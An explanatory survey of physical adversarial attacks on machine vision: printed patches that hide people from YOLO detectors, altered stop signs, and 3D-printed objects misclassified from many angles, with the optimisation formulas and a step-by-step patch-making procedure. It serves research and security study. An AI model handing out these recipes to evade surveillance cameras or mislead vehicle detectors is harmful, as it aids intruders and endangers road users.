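# Physical adversarial examples against machine vision, and attacks on the observations of reinforcement-learning agents

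## What is an adversarial example, and what does a physical one add?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has designed to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. For example, detection software draws a box labelled "person" around someone standing in front of a camera. When the person holds up a square of cardboard, about 40 centimetres across, with a particular pattern printed on it, the box disappears, although the person is still plainly visible in the picture. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, computed such a pattern and filmed it in use against YOLOv2, a popular detection program at the time. They warned that an intruder could carry one to avoid being detected by a surveillance camera.

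The cardboard is an adversarial patch, a visible pattern confined to one region and optimised to change a model's output wherever it appears. Holding it up is a physical attack because the attacker changes something in the scene, rather than the camera or the software, and the change reaches the model through its own sensor.

### What the models take in and put out

An image classifier takes in a picture as a list of its pixels' brightness values and outputs a probability for each label in a fixed set. It gives one answer for the whole picture, even if the picture shows both a banana and a notebook.

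An object detector draws boxes around objects and labels each one. *You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015) introduced the YOLO family of detectors. The first version divides the picture into a 7 by 7 grid and predicts two candidate boxes for each cell, 98 in all. For each box, the network outputs a position, a size and a confidence value, which combines the chance that the box holds any object with how well the box fits it. For each cell, it also outputs a probability for each of 20 classes, assuming an object is there. The program multiplies each box's confidence by its cell's class probabilities to get a score for each class, and discards boxes that score below a threshold. Several of the remaining boxes may surround the same object, so a last step, non-maximum suppression, keeps the box with the highest score and deletes those that overlap it heavily.

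YOLOv2, which *YOLO9000* (2016) introduced, uses a finer grid of 13 by 13 cells with five candidate boxes each, or 845 in all. Each box has class scores and an objectness score, which is the detector's estimate of how likely the box is to contain any object. Suppose a box around a person has an objectness of 0.9 and a "person" score of 0.8. Their product, 0.72, is above the threshold of 0.4 that Thys and colleagues used. If a printed pattern lowers the objectness to 0.3, the product falls to 0.24 and the detector discards the box.

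To hide a person from a detector, the attacker has to suppress all of the many candidate boxes that cover that person, because any box that remains counts as a detection. According to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), detectors are harder to attack than classifiers partly because the attack has to succeed in many boxes of different sizes at once.

According to *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), most detectors built on convolutional networks (the long-standing type of neural network for images) still use non-maximum suppression, but YOLO26 by default skips it and outputs at most 300 detections per image. YOLO26 also offers a denser output of 8,400 candidates, each with four box coordinates and one score per class. This output has no separate objectness score, so an attacker who wants to hide a person from it has to lower the "person"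 score itself.

A policy is the rule by which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, turns observations into actions. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field, sets out the cycle. The world is in some state, and the agent receives an observation of it. The policy picks an action, the world moves to a new state, and the agent collects a reward, a number that measures how good the step was. The cycle repeats until the episode ends. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the total of the rewards from a given moment on, with later rewards counting for less:

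$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away.

An agent usually observes only part of its environment's state. A robot in a maze sees only the view ahead, perhaps with sensor noise, and the same view of a door may fit several places that call for different actions. An attacker can exploit this with an observation perturbation, which changes what the agent observes without changing the maze. The policy then picks an action that would have suited some other place. This lowers the agent's return over the episode, and the harm can outlast the attack because one bad action may lead to a state from which the agent can't recover, even with good actions.

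### Finding the input

Researchers had studied ways to evade spam filters since at least 2004. According to NIST, two groups independently found in 2013 that they could compute adversarial examples by gradient-based optimisation, the family of methods used to train neural networks.

One of them was Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a conference paper of 2013 that went online later. They considered a classifier that computes a score $g(x)$ and flags the input as malicious when the score is positive. The attacker starts from a malicious sample $x_0$ and solves

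$$\min_x \; g(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x, x_0) \le d_{\max}.$$

The limit $d_{\max}$, called the perturbation budget, caps how far the attacker may move from the original. Biggio and colleagues argued that the attacker should use the whole budget and not stop as soon as the score turns negative, because a defender could catch a marginal sample by shifting the threshold a little. They tested the attack on PDF files that carried malware. Removing content from such a file tends to break it, so they allowed only additions. After 5 to 10 added keywords, a linear classifier almost always classified the file as harmless. Neural networks were harder to evade at first because their score was nearly flat in places, so the optimiser had no direction to follow. The attack worked better with an added term that moved the file towards typical harmless ones.

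The other group, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, worked on images and coined the term "adversarial example". They turned the problem round. They fixed the wrong label $l$ in advance and looked for the smallest change $r$ that produces it:

$$\min_r \; \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m.$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, $m$ is the number of pixel values, and the last condition keeps every value within the valid range for an image. The direction of a change evidently matters far more than its size. On handwritten digits, changes of about 0.06 per pixel made a small network misread every image. Random noise about sixteen times as strong made the digits hardly readable for people, but models still classified about half of them correctly.

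This method needed a slow search for each image. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the search with a single step, the fast gradient sign method. Let $J(\theta, x, y)$ be the loss, the quantity that training reduces, for a model with parameters θ, an input $x$ and the correct label $y$. Training adjusts θ and leaves the picture alone. The attacker leaves θ alone and asks how the loss would respond to each pixel, which is what the gradient $\nabla_x J$ records. Then every pixel moves by the same small amount ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

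$$\eta = \epsilon \, \operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right), \qquad x' = x + \eta.$$

In practice, attackers also clip the result to valid pixel values, as the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes. The formula above pushes the model towards any wrong answer. To get a particular wrong answer, the attacker replaces $y$ with the desired label and subtracts the step. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) presents both versions.

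A linear score shows why such small steps add up. Take a picture with 10,000 pixels on a scale from 0 to 1, and a score that multiplies each pixel by a weight $w_i$ and sums the results. Let the weights have an average absolute size of 0.01, and let the attacker change each pixel by 0.01, which is two or three of the 256 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. If every change has the same sign as its weight, all the contributions point the same way:

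$$\sum_i w_i \eta_i = \epsilon \sum_i |w_i| = 0.01 \times 0.01 \times 10{,}000 = 1.0.$$

Reversing the signs lowers the score by 1.0. If the model chooses between two labels by whether the score is above zero, a picture that scored 0.5 now scores −0.5 and gets the other label. Changes of the same size with random signs mostly cancel out. If all the weights are 0.01 in size, random signs typically move the score by about 0.01, a hundredth as much as the attack does. The attack also gets stronger at higher resolution, because more pixels contribute to the change in score even though no single pixel changes by more than before.

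Neural networks are not linear, so the formula is an approximation for them, but it works well enough. Goodfellow and colleagues got a network to classify a panda as a gibbon by changing each pixel by no more than the smallest step in the image encoding. One of their networks misread 89.4% of altered handwritten digits, though with an ε of 0.25, a change that a person can easily see. They attributed the weakness to near-linearity, which is one of several proposed explanations. Stronger attacks repeat the step many times and bring the image back within the allowed change after each one.

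### What the attacker wants and knows

Security researchers describe an attack by its threat model, which specifies what the attacker wants, knows and may change.

An attacker may want a detector to miss an object or to mislabel it. When Thys and colleagues lowered the class score for "person", the detector tended to switch to another class, and one of their patterns came to look like a teddy bear to both the detector and people. When they lowered the objectness score instead, the detection box disappeared. Either result defeats an alarm that responds only to "person", but a vehicle that brakes for any object in its path would still brake for a mislabelled person. Similarly, someone attacking a face recognition system may want only to avoid recognition, or may want to pass as a particular other person.

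Experimenters measure success in different ways. Recall is the share of objects present that the detector finds, and a pattern that hides objects well lowers it. The attack success rate is the share of trials in which the attack works, so it depends on what counts as a trial. If a pattern hides the person carrying it in 90% of frames, the detector still finds that person in two or three frames of every second of ordinary video, and the attack would fail against an alarm that sounds at the first detection.

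A white-box attacker has full access to the model, including its parameters, and can compute gradients directly. A black-box attacker has no such access and can at most submit inputs and read the outputs, but can attack a substitute model and hope for transfer, which is success against a model that the attack was not optimised on. Biggio and colleagues trained a substitute on only 100 files, labelled by the classifier under attack, and evaded the original almost as often as with full knowledge. Transfer between image models was less reliable in early tests. Szegedy and colleagues made adversarial digits that one small network always misread, while five other models misread between 2% and 29% of them, including some digits that those models already got wrong without any attack.

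The cardboard square was used in a white-box attack on YOLOv2, and its makers reported that their patches did not transfer well to detectors with quite different designs. NIST defends white-box tests as a way to learn how a system performs against the worst possible adversary. Such tests are weaker evidence of what an outsider could do to a camera without knowing its software.

### From pixels to printed objects

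Most early work kept the change too small for people to notice, and NIST's definition still describes an adversarial example as similar to the original input. The cardboard square does not fit that description. *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) had dropped the requirement that the change be hard to notice two years before Thys and colleagues. It limited the area the attacker could change, instead of the amount each pixel could change, so the attacker could alter a small region of the picture freely but nothing outside it. In its example, a classifier labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. When a printed sticker was placed beside the banana, the same classifier reported a toaster with 99% confidence.

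Brown and colleagues argued that even a visible pattern may go unchallenged, because many systems run without anybody checking each input, and people who notice the sticker may take it for art. Their patch also did not depend on the rest of the picture, so somebody could compute it once and share it for others to print. The gradient sign method, by contrast, produces a change that fits only one picture.

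The distinction between digital and physical attacks is a separate one, since an attacker can also paste a patch into an image file. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World*, draw the line at the camera. A digital attack alters pixel values after the camera has produced them. A physical attack alters the object in front of the camera, or interferes with the imaging itself, for example with a transparent film over the lens. If $c$ stands for everything the camera does, $s$ for the scene, $v$ for the viewing conditions and $p$ for the printed pattern, the two attacks give the model different inputs:

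$$\text{digital: } f(x + \eta) \qquad\qquad \text{physical: } f\big(c(s \text{ with } p,\; v)\big).$$

A printed pattern gives an attacker a considerable advantage because it doesn't require breaking into the surveillance system. Someone who could rewrite the pixels inside that system could probably just delete the recording, and would hardly need an adversarial example.

In exchange, the attacker gives up control of the pixels. A printer cannot reproduce every colour the optimiser might choose, and the attacker cannot change the background. A faint change would be lost between the paper and the sensor, so physical patterns are usually conspicuous. The harder constraint is $v$, because the attacker fixes $p$ when printing it, while distance, angle and light change with every step the person takes. A pattern optimised for a single view may stop working in the next.

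## How can a printed pattern survive changes of angle, distance and light?

Researchers first asked a simpler question, whether an adversarial example still works after it is printed and photographed. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) altered photographs with the fast gradient sign method and two attacks that repeat its step, without allowing for the camera's effects. They printed the pictures on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone and gave the cropped results to Inception v3, an image classifier. They pointed the phone roughly straight at each page in normal indoor light, and software used codes in the page's corners to straighten the picture.

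The destruction rate is the share of successfully attacked pictures that the classifier gets right again after they are printed and photographed. A picture counts as successfully attacked if the classifier got it right before the attack and wrong after it. The table gives results for randomly chosen pictures, with each pixel changed by at most 16 of 255 brightness steps.

| Attack | Correct labels, digital file | Correct labels, photograph of print | Destruction rate |
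|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 36% | 36% | 13% |
| Repeated steps | 28% | 49% | 40% |
| Repeated steps towards the least likely label | 1% | 60% | 72% |

For comparison, the classifier correctly identified 71% to 80% of the photographs of unaltered pictures. The attack that worked best on digital files was the least effective once printed. Kurakin and colleagues attributed this to the iterative attacks' reliance on subtle combinations of pixel values. In separate simulations, changes of brightness and contrast had little effect on any of the attacks, but blur, noise and JPEG compression could undo 80% to 90% of the iterative ones.

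*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeated the experiment on six pictures, and the digitally computed changes fared worse. Printing destroyed them, and the classifier labelled the pictures correctly. When the attack instead computed its loss from the classifier's predictions on printed and photographed pictures, accuracy fell to zero in many cases. These patterns worked poorly as digital files.

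### "No need to worry"

Photographing a flat page with a phone is a poor test of whether an attack would work on a road sign seen from a moving car. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, made adversarial versions of 100 photographs of stop signs, aimed at a YOLO detector. They allowed much larger changes than usual to make the attacks more likely to work. Then they printed the signs on A4 paper and photographed them from two distances. At 0.5 metres the detector found 65% of the unaltered signs and 29% of those altered by an iterative attack. At 1.5 metres it found 28% and 27%, so the attack made almost no difference.

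Lu and colleagues also fixed printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera behind the windscreen. The detector rarely made a mistake. In one run it took an altered sign for a sports ball in two frames and recognised it in all the others. They argued that a car could still stop by taking a majority vote over recent frames. They wrote that adversarial examples might be reduced to "a curiosity with little practical impact" if nobody could make ones that work under most viewing conditions.

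The evidence was weaker than the title suggests. At 1.5 metres the detector missed 72% of the unaltered signs, which left little room for any attack to show an effect. Lu and colleagues also designed the attack to lower every number in the detector's output, including the box coordinates, and conceded that this wasted much of the effort. One of their own results pointed the other way. Single-step patterns computed against a traffic-sign classifier worked better on the YOLO detector from further away. At 1.5 metres the detector found 7% of the altered signs and 30% of the unaltered ones, against 47% and 67% at 0.5 metres. These patterns were coarser, so more of each one was still visible from a distance. The test used only 30 signs, but it suggests that each pattern works best at a particular distance, which need not be the shortest.

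None of these attacks accounted for movement when the pattern was computed, so their failure did not show whether a better method would succeed. By December of the same year, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, had themselves built physical objects that fooled detectors, though only with large changes.

### Optimising for many views at once

A general method came from Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. An ordinary targeted attack looks for the altered picture $x'$ that gives the wrong label $y_t$ the highest probability. Expectation over transformation, or EOT, puts the viewing conditions inside the optimisation. Let $t$ be a transformation that turns the attacker's pattern into the picture the model receives, for instance by rotating it, shrinking it and adding noise. The attacker chooses a distribution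 $T$ of such transformations and solves

$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\log P(y_t \mid t(x'))\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[d(t(x'), t(x))\big] < \epsilon, \quad x' \in [0,1]^m.$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over $T$, and $d$ measures how different the altered and original objects look. The budget ε therefore limits the visible difference in what the model receives after the transformation, not the difference between the two files.

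Suppose there are three equally likely views, and an attacker must choose between two patterns. The table gives the logarithm of the target label's probability in each view.

| Pattern | Head-on | From the left | From the right | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.1 | −3.0 | −4.0 | −2.37 |
| B | −0.7 | −0.8 | −0.9 | −0.80 |

Seen head-on, pattern A gives the target label a probability of 90%, against 50% for B. From the sides, A's probability drops to 5% and 2%, while B's drops only to 45% and 41%. Optimising for the head-on view alone favours A, whereas EOT favours B. The logarithm strengthens EOT's preference because it falls steeply as a probability approaches zero, so a very low probability in one view lowers the score more than a near-perfect probability in another can raise it.

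In practice, Athalye and colleagues replaced the hard limit with a penalty:

$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\Big[\log P(y_t \mid t(x')) - \lambda \,\big\|\mathrm{LAB}(t(x')) - \mathrm{LAB}(t(x))\big\|_2\Big].$$

LAB encodes colours so that the distance between two of them roughly matches how different they look to people. The higher the weight λ, the more heavily the optimisation penalises visible changes, so a low λ lets the pattern become conspicuous if that helps the attack.

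The program cannot compute the average over infinitely many views exactly, so it estimates it. At each step it draws a random batch of transformations $t_1, \dots, t_n$, computes how the objective changes with each pixel of the pattern under each transformation, and averages the results. It adjusts the pattern slightly in the resulting direction, clips it to valid colours, and repeats the process with a new batch. Because the views keep changing, the program cannot fit the pattern to only a few of them.

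The calculation needs a gradient through every transformation. That is easy for a rotation or a change of brightness, but a solid object looks quite different from each side. Here the attacker controls the texture, the coloured skin that a graphics program wraps around a 3D model. For a fixed pose and fixed lighting, each pixel on the screen is a weighted sum of texture pixels plus a constant, so the whole picture is

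$$t(x) = Mx + b,$$

where the matrix $M$ records which parts of the texture appear where, and $b$ holds the background. If $g$ is the gradient with respect to the pixels on the screen, the gradient with respect to the texture is $M^{\top} g$. A spot that covers several screen pixels collects a contribution from each of them, and a spot on the far side of the object gets none until a later batch turns it towards the camera. Athalye and colleagues modified an existing renderer to supply $M$ and $b$ for each new pose. They averaged over 40 views at a time and reused up to 32 of them in the next step, because rendering new ones was slow.

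Zhang, Chen and colleagues also pass gradients through a renderer in *PhyCamo*, their 2025 method for camouflaging vehicles. They consider flips, shifts and rescaling too crude to simulate the physical world. To imitate a camera further away, they shrink the scene and use an image-generating model to fill in the missing surroundings.

### The turtle and the baseball

Athalye and colleagues first tested EOT in simulation against Inception v3, using randomly chosen target labels. For 1,000 flat pictures, the classifier gave the target label in an average of 96.4% of random views. For 200 combinations of a 3D object and a target label, the average was 83.4%, and the results varied much more between cases.

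Then they had two objects made on a commercial colour 3D printer and took 100 photographs of each while walking around it. The classifier labelled the turtle as a rifle in 82% of the photographs, as another wrong class in 16%, and as a turtle in 2%. It labelled the baseball as an espresso in 59%, as another wrong class in 31%, and correctly in 10%. Without the adversarial texture, it had recognised the same objects every time. A majority vote over frames, the safeguard that Lu and colleagues proposed, would have returned "rifle" and "espresso".

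This was much stronger evidence about angles than about distance. The simulated camera could view the object from any side, but its greatest distance was only 1.2 times its smallest, while Lu and colleagues had tripled theirs. The attackers also knew the classifier's internals, and they tested only two physical objects. Still, the method spread quickly. Brown and colleagues used EOT for the sticker that made a classifier label a banana as a toaster. At each training step, Thys and colleagues applied random rotations of up to 20 degrees, rescaling, noise and changes of brightness and contrast to the pattern for their cardboard square.

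### Why a wider range of views needs a larger change

A pattern that has to work in many views needs a bigger perturbation budget, because a change that helps in one view may do harm in another. Take again the linear score over 10,000 pixels with weights of 0.01 in size, which moves by 1.0 when the attacker changes every pixel by 0.01. Now add a second view, in which half the weights have the opposite sign. Whatever the attacker does to those 5,000 pixels, a gain in one view is a loss in the other. Only the remaining pixels help in both, and they move each score by

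$$0.01 \times 0.01 \times 5{,}000 = 0.5.$$

To get back to 1.0 in both views, the attacker has to double the change to each pixel, to 0.02. Each added view leaves fewer pixels on which all the views agree.

Athalye and colleagues saw the same tendency. A pattern that only had to withstand rotation by up to 30 degrees needed less change than one that also had to withstand shifts and rescaling. By their measure of visual distance per pixel, the 3D textures differed from their originals about a hundred times as much as the flat pictures did, although the two sets showed different things. If the transformations are severe enough, no amount of change will work. For instance, a transformation that replaced every pixel with a random value would erase the pattern. An attacker who makes a pattern work across more views therefore has to accept a more conspicuous pattern or a weaker effect in each view.

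### Printable colours and smooth shapes

In 2016, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, in *Accessorize to a Crime*, printed spectacle frames that fooled face recognition. They added two penalties to the optimisation that later work took over, one for unprintable colours and one for abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. Thys and colleagues wrote them in a simple form. The non-printability score compares each pixel $p$ of the patch $P$ with the nearest colour in a set $C$ of printable colours:

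$$L_{\text{nps}} = \sum_{p \in P} \; \min_{c \in C} |p - c|.$$

A pixel that already has a printable colour adds nothing. The second penalty, total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

$$L_{\text{tv}} = \sum_{p \in P} \sqrt{h_p^2 + v_p^2}.$$

Here $h_p$ is the difference in value between pixel $p$ and the next pixel in its row, and $v_p$ is the difference between $p$ and the next pixel in its column. The optimiser minimises $L = \alpha L_{\text{nps}} + \beta L_{\text{tv}} + L_{\text{obj}}$, where $L_{\text{obj}}$ is the detector's highest objectness score, and α and β weight the two penalties.

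Smoothness matters most at a distance. A row of eight pixels that alternate between black (0) and white (1) has seven jumps, so its total variation is 7. A row of four black pixels followed by four white ones has one jump, so its total variation is 1. If the camera moves back until each sensor element covers two pixels, the alternating row becomes four identical greys and its pattern is lost. The other row becomes two black pixels followed by two white ones, which preserves its pattern.

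Both penalties are approximations. According to *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026), the set of printable colours has generally been a fixed reference palette rather than a measurement of the printer in use. Athalye and colleagues used no palette. Colours varied between 3D prints, so they added random colour errors to the transformations and looked for a texture that would work despite them. They expected that a more exact model of the printer would have allowed a fainter pattern.

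### What the camera does to the picture

Random rotations and changes of brightness imitate conditions in front of the lens, but the picture also depends on the camera's image signal processor. It turns raw sensor readings into a picture by removing noise, balancing colours and adjusting contrast, and each manufacturer does this differently. *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* (2021) described attacks tuned to the processing or the lens of one particular camera. These attacks produced the intended wrong label more than 90% of the time but did not affect other cameras, even those feeding the same classifier.

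Most attackers would want a pattern that works on any camera. In the 2024 conference paper *Revisiting Adversarial Patches for Designing Camera-Agnostic Attacks against Person Detection*, Wei, Wang and colleagues photographed a person with a patch made by the method of Thys and colleagues. They took 20 pictures with each of two cameras and four phones, then ran YOLOv5, a later detector in the YOLO family, on the pictures. The patch hid the person in 35% of the pictures from one camera and in none of those from an iPhone.

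To make a sturdier patch, they trained a neural network to imitate an image signal processor with six adjustable settings. The optimisation then alternates between two moves. It improves the patch for the current settings, and then it changes the settings to whatever weakens the patch most. With $P$ for the patch, $\Theta$ for the settings and $S$ for the strength of the attack, this replaces the average of EOT with the worst case:

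$$\text{average: } \max_P \; \mathbb{E}_{\Theta}\big[S(P, \Theta)\big] \qquad\qquad \text{worst case: } \max_P \; \min_{\Theta} \; S(P, \Theta).$$

The worst-case patch hid the person in 90% to 100% of the pictures, depending on the device. The range was 50% to 80% when Wei and colleagues varied the settings at random, and 55% to 85% without a camera model. Random variation therefore did not clearly help, and the camera cannot account for the whole gap between the old patch and the new one. The six devices are a fair sample of consumer hardware, but 20 pictures per device leave some doubt about the exact percentages.

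### What happens at 40 metres

Most simulations imitate distance by shrinking the pattern. Cheng, Hu and colleagues, in *Full-Distance Evasion of Pedestrian Detectors in the Physical World*, also from 2024, found that this goes wrong in three ways. Air scatters light, which makes distant colours drift towards the colour of the sky. The lens filter and the sensor blur small objects more, relative to their size. Finally, the camera sharpens the picture and changes its contrast. The haze follows a simple law:

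$$I_d = I_0 \, e^{-\beta d} + I_{\text{sky}} \left(1 - e^{-\beta d}\right).$$

Here $I_0$ is the colour of the object close up, $I_{\text{sky}}$ is the colour of the sky, $d$ is the distance, and β (unrelated to the weight above) is larger in hazier air. Cheng and colleagues built all three effects into a converter with only 15 adjustable numbers. They fitted these numbers to photographs of printed pictures, shot from seven distances between 4 and 40 metres.

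A better simulation revealed a second difficulty, which was that the broad shapes that work at long range differ from those that work close up. A nearby detector responds to both the broad shapes and the fine texture of a pattern, but only the broad shapes remain visible from far away. The solution was to optimise the broad shapes first, mainly on distant views, and then hold them nearly fixed while optimising the fine texture for close views.

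They tested printed patches of 72 by 50 centimetres against YOLOv5, at distances from 3.5 to 41 metres, and measured the share of pictures in which the detector missed the person. Averaged over the distances, this share was 74% for the patch with both additions, 65% with the converter alone, 22% with neither, and 5% for a random pattern.

Cheng and colleagues also tried strengthening the random noise and colour changes in EOT, hoping to cover the effects of distance. The success rate fell from 22% at the original strength to 10% at three times the strength and 8% at ten times. The pattern had to withstand many conditions that never occur, and these still did not include the conditions that occur at 40 metres. An attacker therefore gains more from simulating real conditions accurately than from simulating a wider range of them.

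The 74% also depends on which detections count against the attack. A detection counted only if it overlapped the person's true outline by at least half, but Cheng and colleagues report that some detectors draw small "person" boxes around human-like shapes in the patterns. Those boxes would still set off an alarm that reacts to any "person" box. Wei and colleagues used a stricter test, counting an attack as failed even if the box covered only half the body.

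### Folds, shadows and erratic results

A pattern worn on the body can also fail because it bends, shifts or falls into shadow. *Physical Adversarial Attacks vs The Sim-to-Real Gap*, by the security firm Two Six Technologies, describes two failed attempts, a kind of result that researchers seldom publish. In the first, a program arranged about 70 small squares of coloured duct tape on a person's clothes in simulation until a detector no longer found the person. The real outfit did not work, because the simulated tape always faced the camera in even light, while the real tape followed the curves of the body and lay partly in shadow. The second attempt used larger pieces of cardboard and tape-covered face masks, which failed because they would not stay in place and face the camera.

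Simulating folds while training a patch can help. *DAP* (Guesmi, 2024) uses this method and reports success rates of up to 82% digitally and 65% in the physical world. The two figures come from different detectors, so the difference between them does not measure the loss from printing.

Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025) ran the most controlled test of distance and angle in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*. They built patches out of larger areas of uniform colour, which survive shrinking better than single pixels do. To compare these fairly with older designs, they showed each patch on a screen in front of life-size cardboard figures, which kept the pose, light and position the same. They measured the detector's scores at distances from 2 to 9 metres and at up to 45 degrees to either side.

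The new patches usually did better than the one by Thys and colleagues, and all of them tended to weaken with distance. But the results were erratic. They jumped suddenly between neighbouring distances, and some patches kept working at extreme angles where one would expect them to fail. The test also used patches shown on a screen, which avoids printing errors. Bagley and colleagues optimised their patches against YOLOv2 and also tested them physically on other detectors, but they left those results out of the paper because the patches transferred too poorly.

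## How does a pattern make a person or vehicle disappear from a detector?

Hiding an object from a detector is harder than fooling a classifier. A classifier fails if one wrong label outscores the right one, but a detector misses an object only if every candidate box on it scores below the confidence threshold. YOLOv2 has 845 candidate boxes for a picture of 416 by 416 pixels. Only some of them lie on the object, and these change as the object moves. Suppose 20 boxes cover a person, and a pattern pushes each of them below the threshold in 95% of pictures. If the boxes failed independently, all 20 would fail in the same picture only 36% of the time. Neighbouring boxes tend to fail together because they depend on much the same pixels, so the attacker's actual success rate would be above 36% but still below 95%.

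The attacker also has to decide what the optimisation should reduce. Take three boxes on a person that score 0.72, 0.65 and 0.30, with a threshold of 0.4. One pattern changes the scores to 0.72, 0.05 and 0.05, and another changes them to 0.39, 0.39 and 0.39. The first pattern gives the lower average, but the detector still finds the person. Attackers therefore often minimise the highest score:

$$\min_{p} \; \max_{s,\,b} \; P(s, b, y).$$

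Here $p$ is the pattern and $P(s, b, y)$ is the score for label $y$ in box $b$ of grid cell $s$. Once the highest score falls below another box's score, the next steps reduce that box's score instead.

### Stop signs

In 2017 it was still doubtful that a pattern could hide a real object from a detector. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) tested altered stop signs that had fooled a classifier given pictures cropped to the sign. The signs did not fool the detectors YOLO and Faster R-CNN, which had to find the sign themselves. The paper argued that a detector places its boxes imprecisely, so a pattern has to keep working when the box shifts, as well as when the distance, angle or light changes.

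Two groups succeeded the following year. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, minimised the highest "stop sign" score across the 1,805 boxes in YOLOv2's finer grid. Their first patterns failed as soon as the sign moved to another part of the picture, so they randomly moved and rotated the sign during optimisation. They tested a pair of rectangular stickers and a full-size poster that covered the sign. Each video began about 9 metres from the sign and ended when the sign left the picture. They also ran the videos through Faster R-CNN, which they had not used to make the patterns. The table gives the share of frames in which the detector missed the sign.

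| Detector | Setting | Poster | Stickers |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | Indoors | 85.6% | 85.0% |
| YOLOv2 | Outdoors | 72.5% | 63.5% |
| Faster R-CNN | Indoors | 85.9% | 58.9% |
| Faster R-CNN | Outdoors | 40.2% | 18.9% |

These figures have no control, since Eykholt and colleagues did not report how often the detectors missed an unaltered sign. Faster R-CNN also reported a sign only at a confidence of 80% or more, while YOLOv2 needed 10%, so part of the apparent transfer may come from the stricter threshold. Even in the outdoor poster test, YOLOv2 found the sign in 59 of 215 frames. Eykholt and colleagues noted that a real vehicle would probably act on the majority of frames, but they tested only the detector, not a vehicle's full control system.

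They also tried the reverse attack. Stickers on a wall and a cupboard made YOLOv2 detect nonexistent stop signs in 25% to 79% of frames, depending on the video.

*ShapeShifter* (Chen, Cornelius and colleagues, 2018) directly attacked Faster R-CNN, a detector that works in two stages. A first network proposes regions that may contain an object, and a second one classifies each region and refines its box. The attack has to mislead the second network in every region that covers the sign. Between the two stages, the program discards overlapping regions, and gradients cannot pass through that step. Chen and colleagues therefore ran the first stage, held the surviving regions fixed while they improved the pattern, and then ran the first stage again.

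In the road test, they put an altered sign next to a real one in a car park and drove towards the pair from about 60 metres away, at 8 to 24 kilometres an hour. The detector found the real sign in every frame. The results for three altered signs were as follows.

| Intended label | Frames | Detected as stop sign | Detected as something else | Not detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 405 | 1 | 190 | 214 |
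| Sports ball | 445 | 0 | 161 | 284 |
| Any wrong label | 367 | 0 | 6 | 361 |

Chen and colleagues designed their patterns to make the detector mislabel signs, but it mostly failed to detect the signs at all. To produce a specific wrong label, a pattern must lower the detector's confidence in the correct label and raise its confidence in the wrong one above the threshold, here 30%. From far away, the patterns often did only the first. This test is stronger evidence than the earlier videos because it used a real sign, though the car drove slowly and the attackers had full access to the detector.

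The signs did not transfer reliably to other detectors. Chen and colleagues tested seven, giving each one 15 indoor photographs of each sign. Six detectors found a stop sign in all 15 photographs of the sign designed to produce any wrong label. The "person" sign fooled some detectors more often. One found a stop sign in only one photograph, but another found it in all 15.

### Hiding people

Stop signs are flat and nearly identical, whereas people differ in shape, clothing and pose. Thys and colleagues therefore optimised their cardboard patch on many photographs of different people. Each round of the optimisation had five steps:

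1. They ran YOLOv2 on photographs of pedestrians and recorded the boxes that it drew around people.
2. They applied random transformations to the current patch, which began as random pixels, and pasted it over the middle of each box.
3. They ran YOLOv2 on the patched photographs and took the highest objectness score that remained.
4. They added the two penalties for unprintable colours and abrupt changes between pixels.
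5. They computed how the total would respond to each pixel of the patch and adjusted the patch accordingly. The detector's own parameters stayed fixed.

The procedure needs no human labelling, because the detector marks where the people are. An attacker could therefore make a patch using footage from the camera's location. Thys and colleagues expected such a patch to work better there, but they did not test this.

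They compared three versions of the third step. One minimised the "person" score, one minimised the objectness score, and one minimised their product. They then pasted the finished patches into photographs not used for the optimisation and measured recall at a threshold of 0.4.

| Patch | Recall |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Random noise | 87.14% |
| Class score minimised | 77.58% |
| Product of class and objectness minimised | 39.31% |
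| Objectness minimised | 26.46% |

The noise patch hid about 13% of the people just by covering part of their bodies. The best pattern therefore accounts for the drop in detection from 87% to 26%, not the full drop from 100%.

Objectness was the best target partly because of how YOLOv2 computes its scores. The detector multiplies objectness by a class score, which *YOLO9000* defines as a label's probability if the box does contain an object. These probabilities add up to one in each box, so if the attacker lowers "person", another label has to rise, and the pattern may have to resemble some other object, as the teddy-bear patch did. If objectness stays at 0.9, the "person" probability also has to fall below 0.44 in every box to bring the product under 0.4. If the attacker instead lowers objectness to 0.3, no label in that box can score more than 0.3.

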